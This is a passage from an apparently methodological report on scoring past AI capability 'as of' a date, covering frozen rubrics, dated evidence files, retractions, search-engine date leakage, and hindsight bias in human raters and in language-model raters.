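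If the writers later find a mistake, they should correct it, give the rubric a new version number and score every date again. *A Definition of AGI* shows why the version number is necessary. The early version described general knowledge as what "most members of society" know, and the later one changed this to what most well-educated people know. That sounds like a higher standard, but both models kept the same scores for general knowledge. Both versions have the same title, and Fourati's 24% relies on the one with the extra point, so anyone who cites these figures needs to say which version they come from.

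### Floors made by present-day criteria

A rubric can follow all of these rules and still barely distinguish between past levels of capability, because its writers tend to think of what current AI does badly. All nine of the OECD's ratings are at level 2 or 3, which the OECD attributes to how it built the scales. The experts put the advances AI had already made at the lower levels and those it had yet to make at the upper levels. The AI of 2024 therefore ended up near the middle, leaving only one or two levels below it for decades of earlier progress.

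A rubric written in 2026 could put the AI of 1995 at its floor. The opposite can happen with an old rubric. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts a suggestion by the writer's friend that most people in 1995 would have considered today's AI humanlike. If so, a rubric written that year might put the AI of 2026 at its ceiling.

ARC-AGI-2 is an extreme case. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 3% on it, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. GPT-2 and GPT-4.5 lack o3's training in step-by-step reasoning, so both would probably score about zero. A criterion based on ARC-AGI-2 would show almost no difference between them, even though OpenAI released them six years apart and they differ enormously on most other measures.

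Such a criterion can also make progress look more sudden than it was. Forrester reports that the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from about 1% to Astra's 62.7% in six months. A series based on that test would be flat for years and then rise sharply, even though models were improving at other tasks during those years.

The mathematics domain in *A Definition of AGI* has a less obvious floor. The easier of its two arithmetic points requires calculations such as 2,405 times 61. GPT-3 got only 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, so it would almost certainly miss that point and would probably score 0 out of 10 for mathematics. GPT-2 would get the same score, although GPT-3 had learned to add two-digit numbers perfectly. The domain also has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has all 10 points, so the domain can't show that Gemini-3.1-Pro later beat it by nine points on the olympiad problems in *MathNet*.

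The choice of domains is less biased than the choice of thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues included long-term memory because psychologists consider it part of human intelligence, and they would have included it even if GPT-5 had been good at it. But the tests within each domain often require performance close to that of an educated adult, so weaker systems can earn few points.

Rubric writers can add lower levels, much as METR added very short tasks, but they face the same risk of fitting the levels to what they know the old systems could do. School curricula are a safer guide for mathematics, because teachers decided long ago that two-digit addition comes before word problems. Curricula work less well across different abilities, because AI doesn't learn them in the same order as people. GPT-5, for example, has full marks for calculus and none for following a rhythm, so each ability needs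 its own scale.

Even a good rubric will sometimes give the same score to several dates in a row. The forecaster should check other evidence before concluding that nothing improved, especially if the score is at the bottom of the scale.

### A running percentage

A forecaster could keep a running estimate instead of using fixed criteria. Alan Thompson, an Australian AI commentator, publishes a "conservative countdown to AGI", a single percentage that he updates as new results come out. Such an estimate can reflect any kind of advance, including one that no rubric writer thought of, so it is less likely to stay at zero for years.

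The weakness is that a point may not mean the same thing from one year to the next. The estimate also has less room to rise as it approaches 100%, so its increases must get smaller, and a chart of the countdown could show a slowdown even if AI is improving faster than before.

Each entry in the countdown was scored at the time, so the countdown is a useful record of what one close observer thought on each date. To find out how much AI improved between two entries, a forecaster would have to rescore the evidence from both dates on the same frozen rubric.

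## What counts as evidence that was public at the time?

Once the rubric is frozen, an as-of score depends on the evidence file, which is the dated collection of public documents and results that a rater may use for one as-of date. Building the file takes more than sorting documents by the dates they carry, because a document's date often isn't the day outsiders could first read it, and the text may have changed since.

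### Four dates for each claim

Each entry in the file is a claim that a system can do something. A rater should look for four dates: when the system could first do it, when someone published the claim, when someone checked it, and when someone corrected it.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model and covering 372 mathematics problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The folder for one of the three, on a question in geometry, has 18 September 2026 in its name, so the model had probably written that manuscript by then. The proof was wrong, so the entry for when the model could first prove the result has to stay blank.

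A claim's publication date determines whether it enters the file. The date it was checked affects how much weight a careful reader could have given it, and the date it was corrected marks when it changes or drops out. The date the capability arose matters for a hindsight score but not for an as-of score. A rater can usually only place that date somewhere between the end of a system's training and its first successful demonstration.

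### What the companies had and what outsiders knew

The public frontier can trail private capability by months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its safety report on the model. The company released it about seven months later, on 14 March 2023, as *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) reported that day. An as-of score for December 2022 therefore has to leave GPT-4 out. A hindsight score for the private frontier in that month includes it, but OpenAI kept adjusting the model before release, so the March results may overstate what it could do in December.

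Microsoft opened a new chatbot in its Bing search engine to some users in February 2023, but did not confirm until 14 March that the chatbot ran on GPT-4. A conversation that a user posted in February was public evidence of what AI could do as soon as it was posted, but it became public evidence of what GPT-4 could do only on 14 March.

Outsiders can also know about a model that they can't use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability. Under the first section's definition, Mythos joined the public frontier that month, because outsiders only need to have known about a system for it to count. If "public" meant open to ordinary customers, the date would be June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use. The rubric has to state which meaning applies.

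Mythos had been announced by 30 April, but evidence about it kept appearing for months. METR added an early version of the model to its time-horizon chart in May. On 1 August, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had reported a few days earlier that it had spent $100,000 running Mythos and found cryptographic weaknesses with it. A file for 30 April can contain neither result.

At least twice, OpenAI has published results before releasing the model that produced them. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presented work by an internal version of Astra, which OpenAI described as "our next major model" in a statement quoted by Willison. When OpenAI announced the October manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it wrote that it was still working to release the model responsible. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model,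 especially if the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, but they can't check a benchmark score this way. A verified proof from an unreleased model therefore deserves full weight, while a developer's benchmark score for such a model deserves less until somebody else can run the test.

### One column for each day

Economists have dealt with this problem for longer. Governments keep revising their figures for output and investment, sometimes decades later, so today's figure for 1968 may differ from the one people saw then. *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes a collection of vintages, each a copy of the data as they stood on a given day, with one for the middle of every quarter since November 1965. The August 1968 vintage has quarterly figures from early 1947 to the second quarter of 1968, as a reader would have found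 them in print that month.

Laid side by side, the vintages form a table with one column for each day. These are a few of the growth rates for American business investment, in per cent a year:

| Period | 1975 vintage | 1985 vintage | 1995 vintage | 1999 vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–54 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| 1969–74 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 1979–84 | – | 4.6 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 1989–94 | – | – | 5.7 | 2.7 |

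Each column contains the data an analyst could see at the time, and each row shows how the estimates for one period changed. The 1995 estimate of investment growth in the early 1990s was 5.7% a year, but in 1999 the estimate was 2.7%. Revisions this large can change judgements about the economy.

Collecting the old figures had taken eight years by the time of the paper. The hardest part was finding out when revisions had become available, because official publications described them without always giving that date. Croushore and Stark included only figures they knew were available on the date in question. Capability files need to follow the same rule and include only results that someone can show were public by the as-of date.

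Much of the fall from 5.7% to 2.7% in their table came from a new method of adjusting for prices, which the government adopted in 1996. In the notation of the first section, both E and R had changed. To avoid this, a capability file should store raw results, with the questions, answers and test conditions where these survive, and leave the levels to the frozen rubric. This can work well. In labour economics, Gan scored every task in a US government database of occupations on a fixed rubric, then did the same for the database's 2026 release. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.996.

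A small table of vintages for GPT-3, made from results in the earlier sections, looks like this:

| Result | 30 June 2020 | 31 March 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 30 June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | about 80% | about 80% | about 80% | about 80% |
| High-school competition problems | – | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| GSM8K, with fine-tuning and a verifier | – | – | 55% | 55% |
| MultiArith, with "Let's think step by step" | – | – | – | about 20% |

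GPT-3 itself didn't improve over these two years. The columns grow because people ran more tests and found better methods. A rater scoring June 2020 may use only the first column.

For each cell, the file should record the source, the four dates as far as they are known, the location of a saved copy, and every earlier value. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, the current version of Croushore and Stark's collection, offers the complete history of each variable and, for some variables, a short version with only the first three published values. The short version is enough for a forecaster who only needs to know how much first reports tend to change.

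### Documents that change

The best evidence of what a web page contained on a given day is a copy saved that day. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine holds dated copies of many pages. A copy from 3 March proves that the page was public by then, though it may have gone up earlier. If that copy lists a model's score on a test as 40% and the next copy, from 20 March, lists it as 45%, the archive doesn't show which figure was on the page on 10 March, so the entry for that day should be "40% to 45%".

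A rater should use the version of a paper that was current on the as-of date. A file for October 2025 should therefore use the 58% score for GPT-5 from the early version of *A Definition of AGI*, even though that figure includes an error.

Other people may rewrite a document too. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say that OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts can be hard to understand and may lack citations, and they invite mathematicians to help improve them. A rater who dates an improved version 6 October would credit outsiders with an understanding that they gained only later. Automatic dates can also be misleading. The page data for the project's announcement give 24 October as the publication date and 23 October as the date of the last change, presumably because the writers scheduled the post in advance. A program that relied on the date of the last change would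 admit the post a day too early.

Leaderboards are harder, since their owners usually overwrite old results. A dated snapshot solves this. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the October results in computer science and related subjects, says it is correct "as of October 7, 2026". OpenAI changed its collection that same day, so the time would have been useful too. The paper marks the groups of results that come with Lean proofs and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". A rater can therefore see what was there and how far a careful reader would have trusted it. Without a snapshot, a page may mix figures from different dates, as METR's did with GPT-5's horizon.

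Some editors announce their changes. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) has a note, dated 7 August, explaining that the magazine corrected a sentence about who had co-written an earlier paper. The note doesn't give the original wording, so a rater who needs it still has to find an old copy. When an editor leaves no note, a rater can discover the change only by comparing copies.

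A claim that was later deleted also belongs in the file, with the dates it appeared and disappeared, because outsiders could read it in between. For example, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had actually found solutions that were already in print, and Weil removed the post. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough* quotes part of it.

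### Results that somebody later withdrew

If people accepted a result on the as-of date but its authors later withdrew it, the rater keeps it in the as-of score and drops it from the hindsight score. The as-of score for the evening of 6 October, S(6 October; R, E(6 October)), uses 722 manuscripts. A day later, the hindsight score for the same date, S(6 October; R, E(7 October)), uses 719, because the withdrawal of the three mathematics manuscripts was public by then. The as-of score for 7 October also leaves them out.

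Removing three manuscripts out of 722 would rarely change a system's level. It matters more that the three failures were linked. One manuscript contained the sign error, and the other two failed because they relied on the same construction. An evidence file should note which results depend on others, or a rater may count three papers with one shared mistake as three independent successes. Counting problems is also safer than counting manuscripts, because OpenAI published nearly two manuscripts per problem.

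A result can be kept as evidence without getting full credit. A reader on 6 October could see OpenAI's warning about the manuscripts without Lean proofs, so the as-of score should reflect that doubt. Weil's post deserved little weight even before anyone refuted it, because a bare announcement gives readers nothing to check.

Later corrections can raise a score as well as lower it. In January 2026, METR revised its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon from 138 minutes to 214. An as-of score for December 2025 has to use the original 138. A rater who would rather use the revised figure probably wants a hindsight score.

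Many corrections take far longer than a day. Science Chronicle (2025) cites a study of retracted COVID-19 research in which the median time to retraction was 29 days for preprints and 139 for journal papers. Thousands of researchers were watching that subject, so errors in other fields may last longer. A paper in a Springer Nature journal claimed in May 2025 that ChatGPT greatly improved students' learning. People had cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

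For this reason, hindsight scores for recent months are the least settled. A rater assessing journal results from the previous month would miss most of the eventual retractions. Waiting about six months before publishing a hindsight score seems a sensible compromise, though even in the COVID-19 study some retractions took longer.

Counting retractions is a poor way to judge how reliable a period's results were. Gan points out that the rate of recorded retractions depends on how often problems occur, how likely somebody is to find them, how quickly they are found, and whether anyone then takes formal action. A year may have few retractions because its researchers were careful or because few people checked their work.

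### Zero, unknown or a range

Most cells in a table of early AI results are empty. The rubric should specify in advance how raters fill them, because that choice can easily change a score by more than a year of progress would.

| Entry | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Zero | The system can't take the input at all, or a clearly stronger system failed the same task |
| Range | Related results limit what the score could be |
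| Unknown | No result bears on the task |

METR's zeros for GPT-2 on the longer software tasks meet the condition for a zero because a far stronger model had failed those tasks. GPT-3's ability to solve grade-school word problems in June 2020 should be scored as a range because its arithmetic results were the only relevant evidence.

Suppose a rubric has ten equal parts and the file for 2021 has evidence on seven. The system passes four of them and fails three. Entering zero for the untested parts gives 40%. Leaving them out gives four out of seven, or 57%. The score should be a range from 40% to 70%, because the system might fail or pass all three untested parts. Now suppose somebody tests those parts in 2022 and the same system passes two. A forecaster who entered zeros would see a rise from 40% to 60%, although the system had not changed.

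Gaps also occur because developers prefer to publish successes. When OpenAI announced its ten results, Willison remarked that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. The success rate can't be calculated without that number, so an August file should record the rate as unknown.

In October, OpenAI did publish statistics on attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports about 4,000 problems, with solutions or progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. Level 5 of the rubric in the first section requires correct answers to more than half of a fair sample of unsolved problems, so these results fall well short of it. A rater who saw only the 372 results, and not the number of attempts, might have awarded Level 5.

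### When better records look like faster progress

Records usually become denser as a subject attracts attention, which can create a trend where none exists. For example, the number of Atlantic tropical storms on record has risen steeply since the late nineteenth century. Landsea, Vecchi and colleagues (2010), in *Impact of Duration Thresholds on Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Counts*, separated these storms by duration. Storms lasting two days or less had gone from fewer than one a year to about five a year since 2000, while longer storms had increased little, if at all.

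Ships could easily miss a short storm in the middle of the ocean, but satellites rarely miss one. The researchers also used old shipping records to estimate how many longer storms had escaped notice. Once they added these to the count, the number of longer storms showed no significant trend.

AI testing has expanded in a similar way, which is why Epoch AI's main index starts only in 2023. Suppose that AI's ability at some task stays the same for years and that any one test has a 30% chance of revealing it. With two tests a year, the ability appears in the record in 51% of years, and with ten, in 97%. A forecaster who dated the ability from its first appearance would tend to place it too late, and one who counted the abilities recorded each year would see a surge as testing increased.

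One remedy, based on Landsea and colleagues' approach, is to count only events that people would have noticed at any date. For AI, these might include defeating a world champion or winning a public competition, but such events are rare. Forecasters can also draw, say, five tests at random from the 50 available for 2026, to match the five available for an earlier year, and repeat this many times. If the apparent progress largely disappears, much of it came from the extra testing. At a minimum, each score should come with the number of tests behind it.

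### Searching the past with a present-day search engine

Raters will often look for old documents by limiting a search engine to results from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether another country would join NATO before 2024, they searched for pages from before the day the question opened and collected about 100 results. A language model then graded each page for information from after that day, on a scale from 0 (nothing relevant) to 4 (the page gave away the answer).

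| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave away the answer | 41% | 55% |

The grades are approximate. When two people graded 134 of the pages, the model gave the same grade as they did 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The figures for questions are high partly because each search collected so many pages, so somebody who reads only the first five results runs a smaller risk.

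Later information leaked in several ways. One page was a database of missile tests, first published in 2017, that its owners had updated with launches up to 2023. Another was a 2016 article whose text had not changed, but the list of related stories beside it included one about a launch in December 2023. A third page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking the date on the page would not have revealed the leak.

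An omission can also leak information from after the as-of date. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, the search returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and included no war. A rater may treat an omission as evidence only if the document dates from before the as-of date. For example, if a thorough 2019 survey of AI mentions no program able to solve word problems, that is fair evidence that none was widely known, but the same omission in a history written in 2026 is not.

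To measure the effect of the leaks, El Lahib and colleagues had a model forecast 93 of the questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The model scored 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.108 with the pages that contained major leaks, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from the leaks. The average effect across the full set of questions would be smaller, because these 93 questions all had at least one page that gave away the answer.

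Pages are more likely to contain information from after the cutoff when the cutoff is earlier, because older pages have had more time to change. This makes it harder to reconstruct what was public at early dates. About 46% of the pages Google returned contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025.

Removing every page with later information still leaves a bias in how a search engine ranks the remaining pages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a search for "October 7", limited to pages from before 2022. The top results included articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with the Israel-Hamas war only in 2023. A similar search for "June 18" showed little sign of bias. A search for AI papers from 2018 would probably favor the ones that later became famous,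 and a rater could easily mistake their high ranking for their standing in 2018.

*FinanceHarness* replaces live search with a collection of more than 100 million articles, using a program to extract each one's publication date. Its search server returns only articles dated on or before the cutoff, and the AI agents have no other access to the web. This makes leaks less likely, but if a publisher edited an article after the cutoff and the collection holds the edited text under the original date, the article would pass the filter. The rule of discarding any run with a detected leak wouldn't help unless someone noticed the edit.

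El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of the web saved before the cutoff, although they didn't test how well this works. They mention one such system, by the company FutureSearch, that shows forecasters only saved pages but still uses Google's current rankings to choose them.

For a capability file, a workable rule is to use ordinary search only to find candidate documents, and to admit a document only if a dated copy survives from on or before the as-of date. Conference programmes and journal contents pages from the period can supply candidates without the influence of modern search rankings. It helps if one person searches and another scores, so that the scorer never sees the rejected pages. If later information reaches the scorer anyway, somebody else can score that date, which is the equivalent of discarding the run, though the new scorer will still have whatever they remember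 about the years that followed.

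## Can raters, human or machine, ignore what happened later?

A person scoring GPT-3 for June 2020 knows how much better later models became, even if the evidence file contains nothing from after that month. A language model doing the same job has probably read about those later models in training. Experiments on people and on models suggest that neither can reliably ignore that knowledge.

### Hindsight bias in people

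Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it happened. The classic evidence comes from Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The war had four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group wasn't told the result. Each of the other four groups read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

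Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In every one, those told that an outcome had happened rated it more likely than those who weren't told the result. The difference ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8.

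In a second experiment, closer to an as-of rater's task, 80 students had to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. The average gain was still 9.2 points, not reliably different from 10.8. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome. Those given an outcome guessed 8.7 points too high for it. People either don't notice how the outcome has changed their judgement or can't undo the change.

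A bias of about 10 percentage points changes a score only in close cases. Suppose a rater awards a level whenever they put the chance that the system met the criterion above 50%. Hindsight would raise an estimate of 30% to about 41%, which is still too low, but it would raise an estimate of 45% to about 56%, and the rater would wrongly award the level. For GPT-3, that could happen at Level 2, where the ruling is based on inference.

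Some of the shift may be sensible. Fischhoff imagines a judge who has seen four very similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas won. If the Gurkhas then win another, that judge has good reason to raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory above 50%. A hindsight score should include such lessons, but in an as-of score they are look-ahead leakage, even if reasonable.

Later studies usually find a smaller effect. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined 122 studies in 1991 and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely, equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Guilbault and colleagues' *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (2004) covered 95 studies and put the difference at about 0.39. If judgements follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means that about 65% of people who know an outcome will rate it as more likely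 than the average person who doesn't. In the 1975 experiment the figure was just over 70%.

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a database of replications, lists three. One, with 890 participants, found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two failed to replicate the effect. Those two come from projects that also studied depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent of each other. The effect is well supported overall, but the evidence doesn't justify subtracting exactly 10.8 points from a rater's estimate to correct for it.

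Warning people about hindsight bias has little effect. Changing how they think about the event may help more, for example by having them explain how it could have turned out differently. Before choosing between two levels, a rater could write down the strongest argument for the lower one.

### What was obvious at the time

Patent examiners face the same problem. An invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field at the relevant time, which in American law is just before the inventor applied. The examiner has to read the solution first and then imagine not knowing it.

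Gregory Mandel, an American law professor, tested how well people can ignore a known outcome in *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006). Mandel gave mock jurors a technical problem and told some of them how the inventor had solved it. In one scenario, about a quarter of the jurors who had not seen the solution thought a solution would have been obvious, compared with about three-quarters of those who had. Telling jurors to guard against hindsight did not eliminate the effect.

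Mandel's gap of around 50 points can't be compared directly with Fischhoff's 10.8 because the two numbers measure different things. Mandel counted yes-or-no answers, and a modest shift in everyone's opinion can change many of them from no to yes. Similarly, a small bias can change many scores on a rubric with levels if many systems are close to a threshold.

American courts partly correct for hindsight by also considering what people did at the time, such as whether others had tried and failed to solve the problem, or whether an industry had wanted a solution for years. Similar evidence exists for some AI methods. Hendrycks and colleagues' failure with written-out solutions in 2021 is better evidence about how obvious the method was than any rater's impression today. But people seldom publish their failures, so most methods have no such record.

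### Many coders on one scale

Political scientists have the most developed system for having experts score the past on a present-day scale. In Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, thousands of experts rate countries as far back as 1789 on hundreds of questions, such as how heavily the government censors the press. V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question for each country since 1900, but usually has far fewer for the nineteenth century.

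On most questions an expert picks a level, often from 0 to 4, and one expert may give a 3 where another would give a 2. V-Dem handles this with a model related to the item response theory used to stitch benchmark scores together. The model treats each country's true position as an unknown point on a line, and estimates each expert's reliability and personal set of thresholds. Suppose a strict expert gives a 3 only to countries above 1.0 on the line, and a lenient one gives a 3 to any country above 0.4. If the strict expert gives a country a 2 and the lenient one gives it a 3, they don't disagree, because both ratings fit a country between 0.4 and 1.0.

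The model can estimate these thresholds only if experts have rated some of the same cases, just as stitching needs models with some tests in common. To create this overlap, V-Dem has experts rate short descriptions of invented countries, so that differences in their answers reflect their standards and not their knowledge. Some experts also rate a second country over many years, or several other countries for a single year. Experts on the nineteenth century continue their ratings to about 1920, two decades into the modern data, to connect the two periods.

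A capability series could use all of these methods. Every rater might score an invented system that gets 80% of three-digit additions and 30% of grade-school word problems right, and someone who rates 2015 to 2020 might also rate 2021 and 2022. Scores for invented systems would show which raters are strict and which are lenient, but they would not reveal hindsight bias, because an invented system has no later history for raters to remember.

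The statistical model also cannot detect a bias that all the experts share, because it works from disagreement between them. Little and Meng raised this possibility in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). V-Dem's scores show democracy declining around the world over roughly the past decade. Little and Meng looked at indicators that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a decline. They suggested that experts might have become gloomier as talk of a democratic crisis spread.

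Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the supposedly objective indicators miss much of how democracies erode, and that V-Dem's own data give little support to the idea that its experts have grown more pessimistic. Their first point is strong, since a government can harass journalists for years before this affects how often incumbents lose elections. The second is harder to settle from the ratings alone, because pessimism that affected every expert equally would look the same as a real decline.

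Raters of past AI are likely to share a bias, because almost anyone qualified to score the AI of 2020 has since used much better systems. That experience could raise scores if raters credit an early model with abilities that came later, or lower them if GPT-3 now seems so weak that they overlook what it could do. Adding more raters would not cancel out either effect.

### Telling a language model to forget

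Language models are tempting raters because they can score thousands of documents cheaply. The simplest precaution against hindsight is to tell the model to use only what was known before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction, with a cutoff of 1 January 2023, on nine models using 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models had probably seen the answers to 201 of the questions, which were settled before any of the models' training data ended. The other 276 were settled after all the training data ended.

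Even with the instruction, the models did clearly better on the questions whose answers they could have seen. If it had worked, they would have forecast both sets about equally well. The instruction removed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. It removed 91% of the gap for questions about business but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data repeat election results far more often. Training data also cover the history of famous AI models well, so a model asked to forget that history may do no better than the models did with elections.

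People's early forecasts on Metaculus had nearly equal Brier scores (lower is better) for the two sets, 0.232 and 0.243, which suggests that the later questions were not much harder. More directly, on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, GPT-5.1, whose training data ended that September, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data ran to around the end of the year, scored 0.136. The two were about equally good on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data.

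In the main experiment, the models answered as if it were the start of 2023. The first set of questions was settled within about 15 months of that date, and the second at least two years after it, so some of the remaining 52% may reflect the difficulty of forecasting further ahead. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 avoids this weakness and still shows a substantial leak.

Reading a model's written reasoning is a poor way to catch leaks. About 98% of the reasoning that Li and colleagues audited didn't mention anything after the cutoff, yet the forecasts still benefited from later knowledge. When asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, one Gemini model gave a starting estimate of 10% to 20% based on past wars, then answered 4%, and there was no ceasefire. A reader can't tell from the text whether the model had a legitimate reason to lower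 its estimate.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) separates three kinds of forgetting. The first is forgetting facts, such as who was president in a given year. The second is forgetting new meanings of words, so a model told it is 2010 should not define TikTok as a video app. The third is forgetting the consequences of later events. A model told it is 2018 should say the next Tokyo Olympics will be in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not happened yet. Three leading models passed about 82.5% of the tests on facts, 70.0% of those on words and only 19.2% of those on consequences. Scoring past capability mostly requires the third kind, because later events affect how a rater reads the evidence even when the file never mentions them.

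The two studies seem to disagree about reasoning models. Li and colleagues found that these models had a larger gap than the others, 0.086 against 0.064. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, reasoning models did far better than others on consequences. DeepSeek-R1 passed about 70% of those tests, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning training, passed about 14%. The two studies probably test different skills. Each question about consequences had two options, so a model that knew about the delay could work out which answer belonged to 2018 and choose it. To give an honest probability, a model must not be influenced by the answer at all, and careful reasoning doesn't guarantee that.

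Some models may not be able to work out which events they have been told to ignore. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 to put shuffled lists of American presidents in chronological order. It got 96% of two-name lists right, 36% of ten-name lists and none of the 30-name lists. Models that reasoned at length made no mistakes, so this problem is probably disappearing, but knowledge of later events can still leak from a model's weights into its ratings.

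### When good and bad answers both prove nothing

OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to ignore later economic data when told to. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) asked it whether American economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter, with instructions to ignore all information after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for quarters from then until its training data ended in October 2023. For later quarters, it was right 40% of the time. The 40% is a rough figure because it covers only about five quarters, but no forecaster who didn't know the outcomes would get 98% of such questions right for more than a decade.

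Lower accuracy would not have shown that the instruction worked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that we cannot infer from a model's forecasts what it would have predicted without the later data. An accurate forecast may come from skill or memory, while an inaccurate one may come from a model that lacks the answer or one that has it but imitates a forecaster who doesn't. Training a model to forget raises the same difficulty, because the model may retain the information and only have learned to keep it out of its output.

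Their argument also distinguishes work that a model can do fairly safely from work that it can't. Copying a reported number or a date out of a document gives the same answer whatever happened next. But when judging whether a 2007 article about housing was optimistic, a model that has read about the 2008 crash may find the article more worrying than its first readers did. For a capability file, a language model can therefore extract scores, dates and test conditions from old papers, but asking it to "list the most promising results of 2020" risks letting later events influence its choices. Even extraction needs spot checks, since a model may fill in a number from memory when the document is unclear.

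Models are also unreliable about what people knew on a given day. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) of the Federal Reserve asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for the government's first published growth figure for each quarter. The answers mixed the first figures with later revisions, and the best match was a weighted average of about 66% first figure and 34% revised figure. The same weights applied to METR's two estimates of GPT-5's time horizon, 138 and 214 minutes, would give about 164 minutes, a number that METR never published.

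Crane and colleagues also found signs that the model's estimate for one quarter drew on growth in the next, even when they told it not to look ahead. They call this evidence preliminary because the pattern appeared only after they controlled for other influences on the estimate. They found clearer evidence that the model often got publication dates wrong by a few days. On a typical day, it had a good chance of treating at least one major economic figure as published when it was not. A model's memory therefore can't supply any of the four dates that an evidence file needs.

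A model also shouldn't list the contents of the file from memory. One task in Liu, Wei and colleagues' *ExAnte* (2026) was to name notable computer science papers that had appeared before a given date. Leaks of later information persisted with every model and prompting method they tried, including one in which the model checked its own answer. Leaks were more common when the cutoff was close to the event, which makes it harder to separate June 2020 from December 2020.

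### Testing a model for memories

A forecaster can at least test whether a model remembers the answers. In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. They then added the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down". The total averaged 0.88 for dates in 2020 and zero for dates in 2024, after the training data ended.

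The model's forecasts from news headlines were more closely related to actual returns where its memory was stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in the memory measure strengthened that relationship by about 32%, compared with about 12% for forecasts of company investment. The size of the leak in one task is therefore a poor guide to its size in another.

The same method would work for capability. Before giving a model the file on GPT-3, the forecaster could ask it what GPT-3 scored on GSM8K. A correct answer would show that the model remembers later results, but a wrong answer would be much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a different question might prompt it to recall them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that every such test gives only a minimum for what a model knows.

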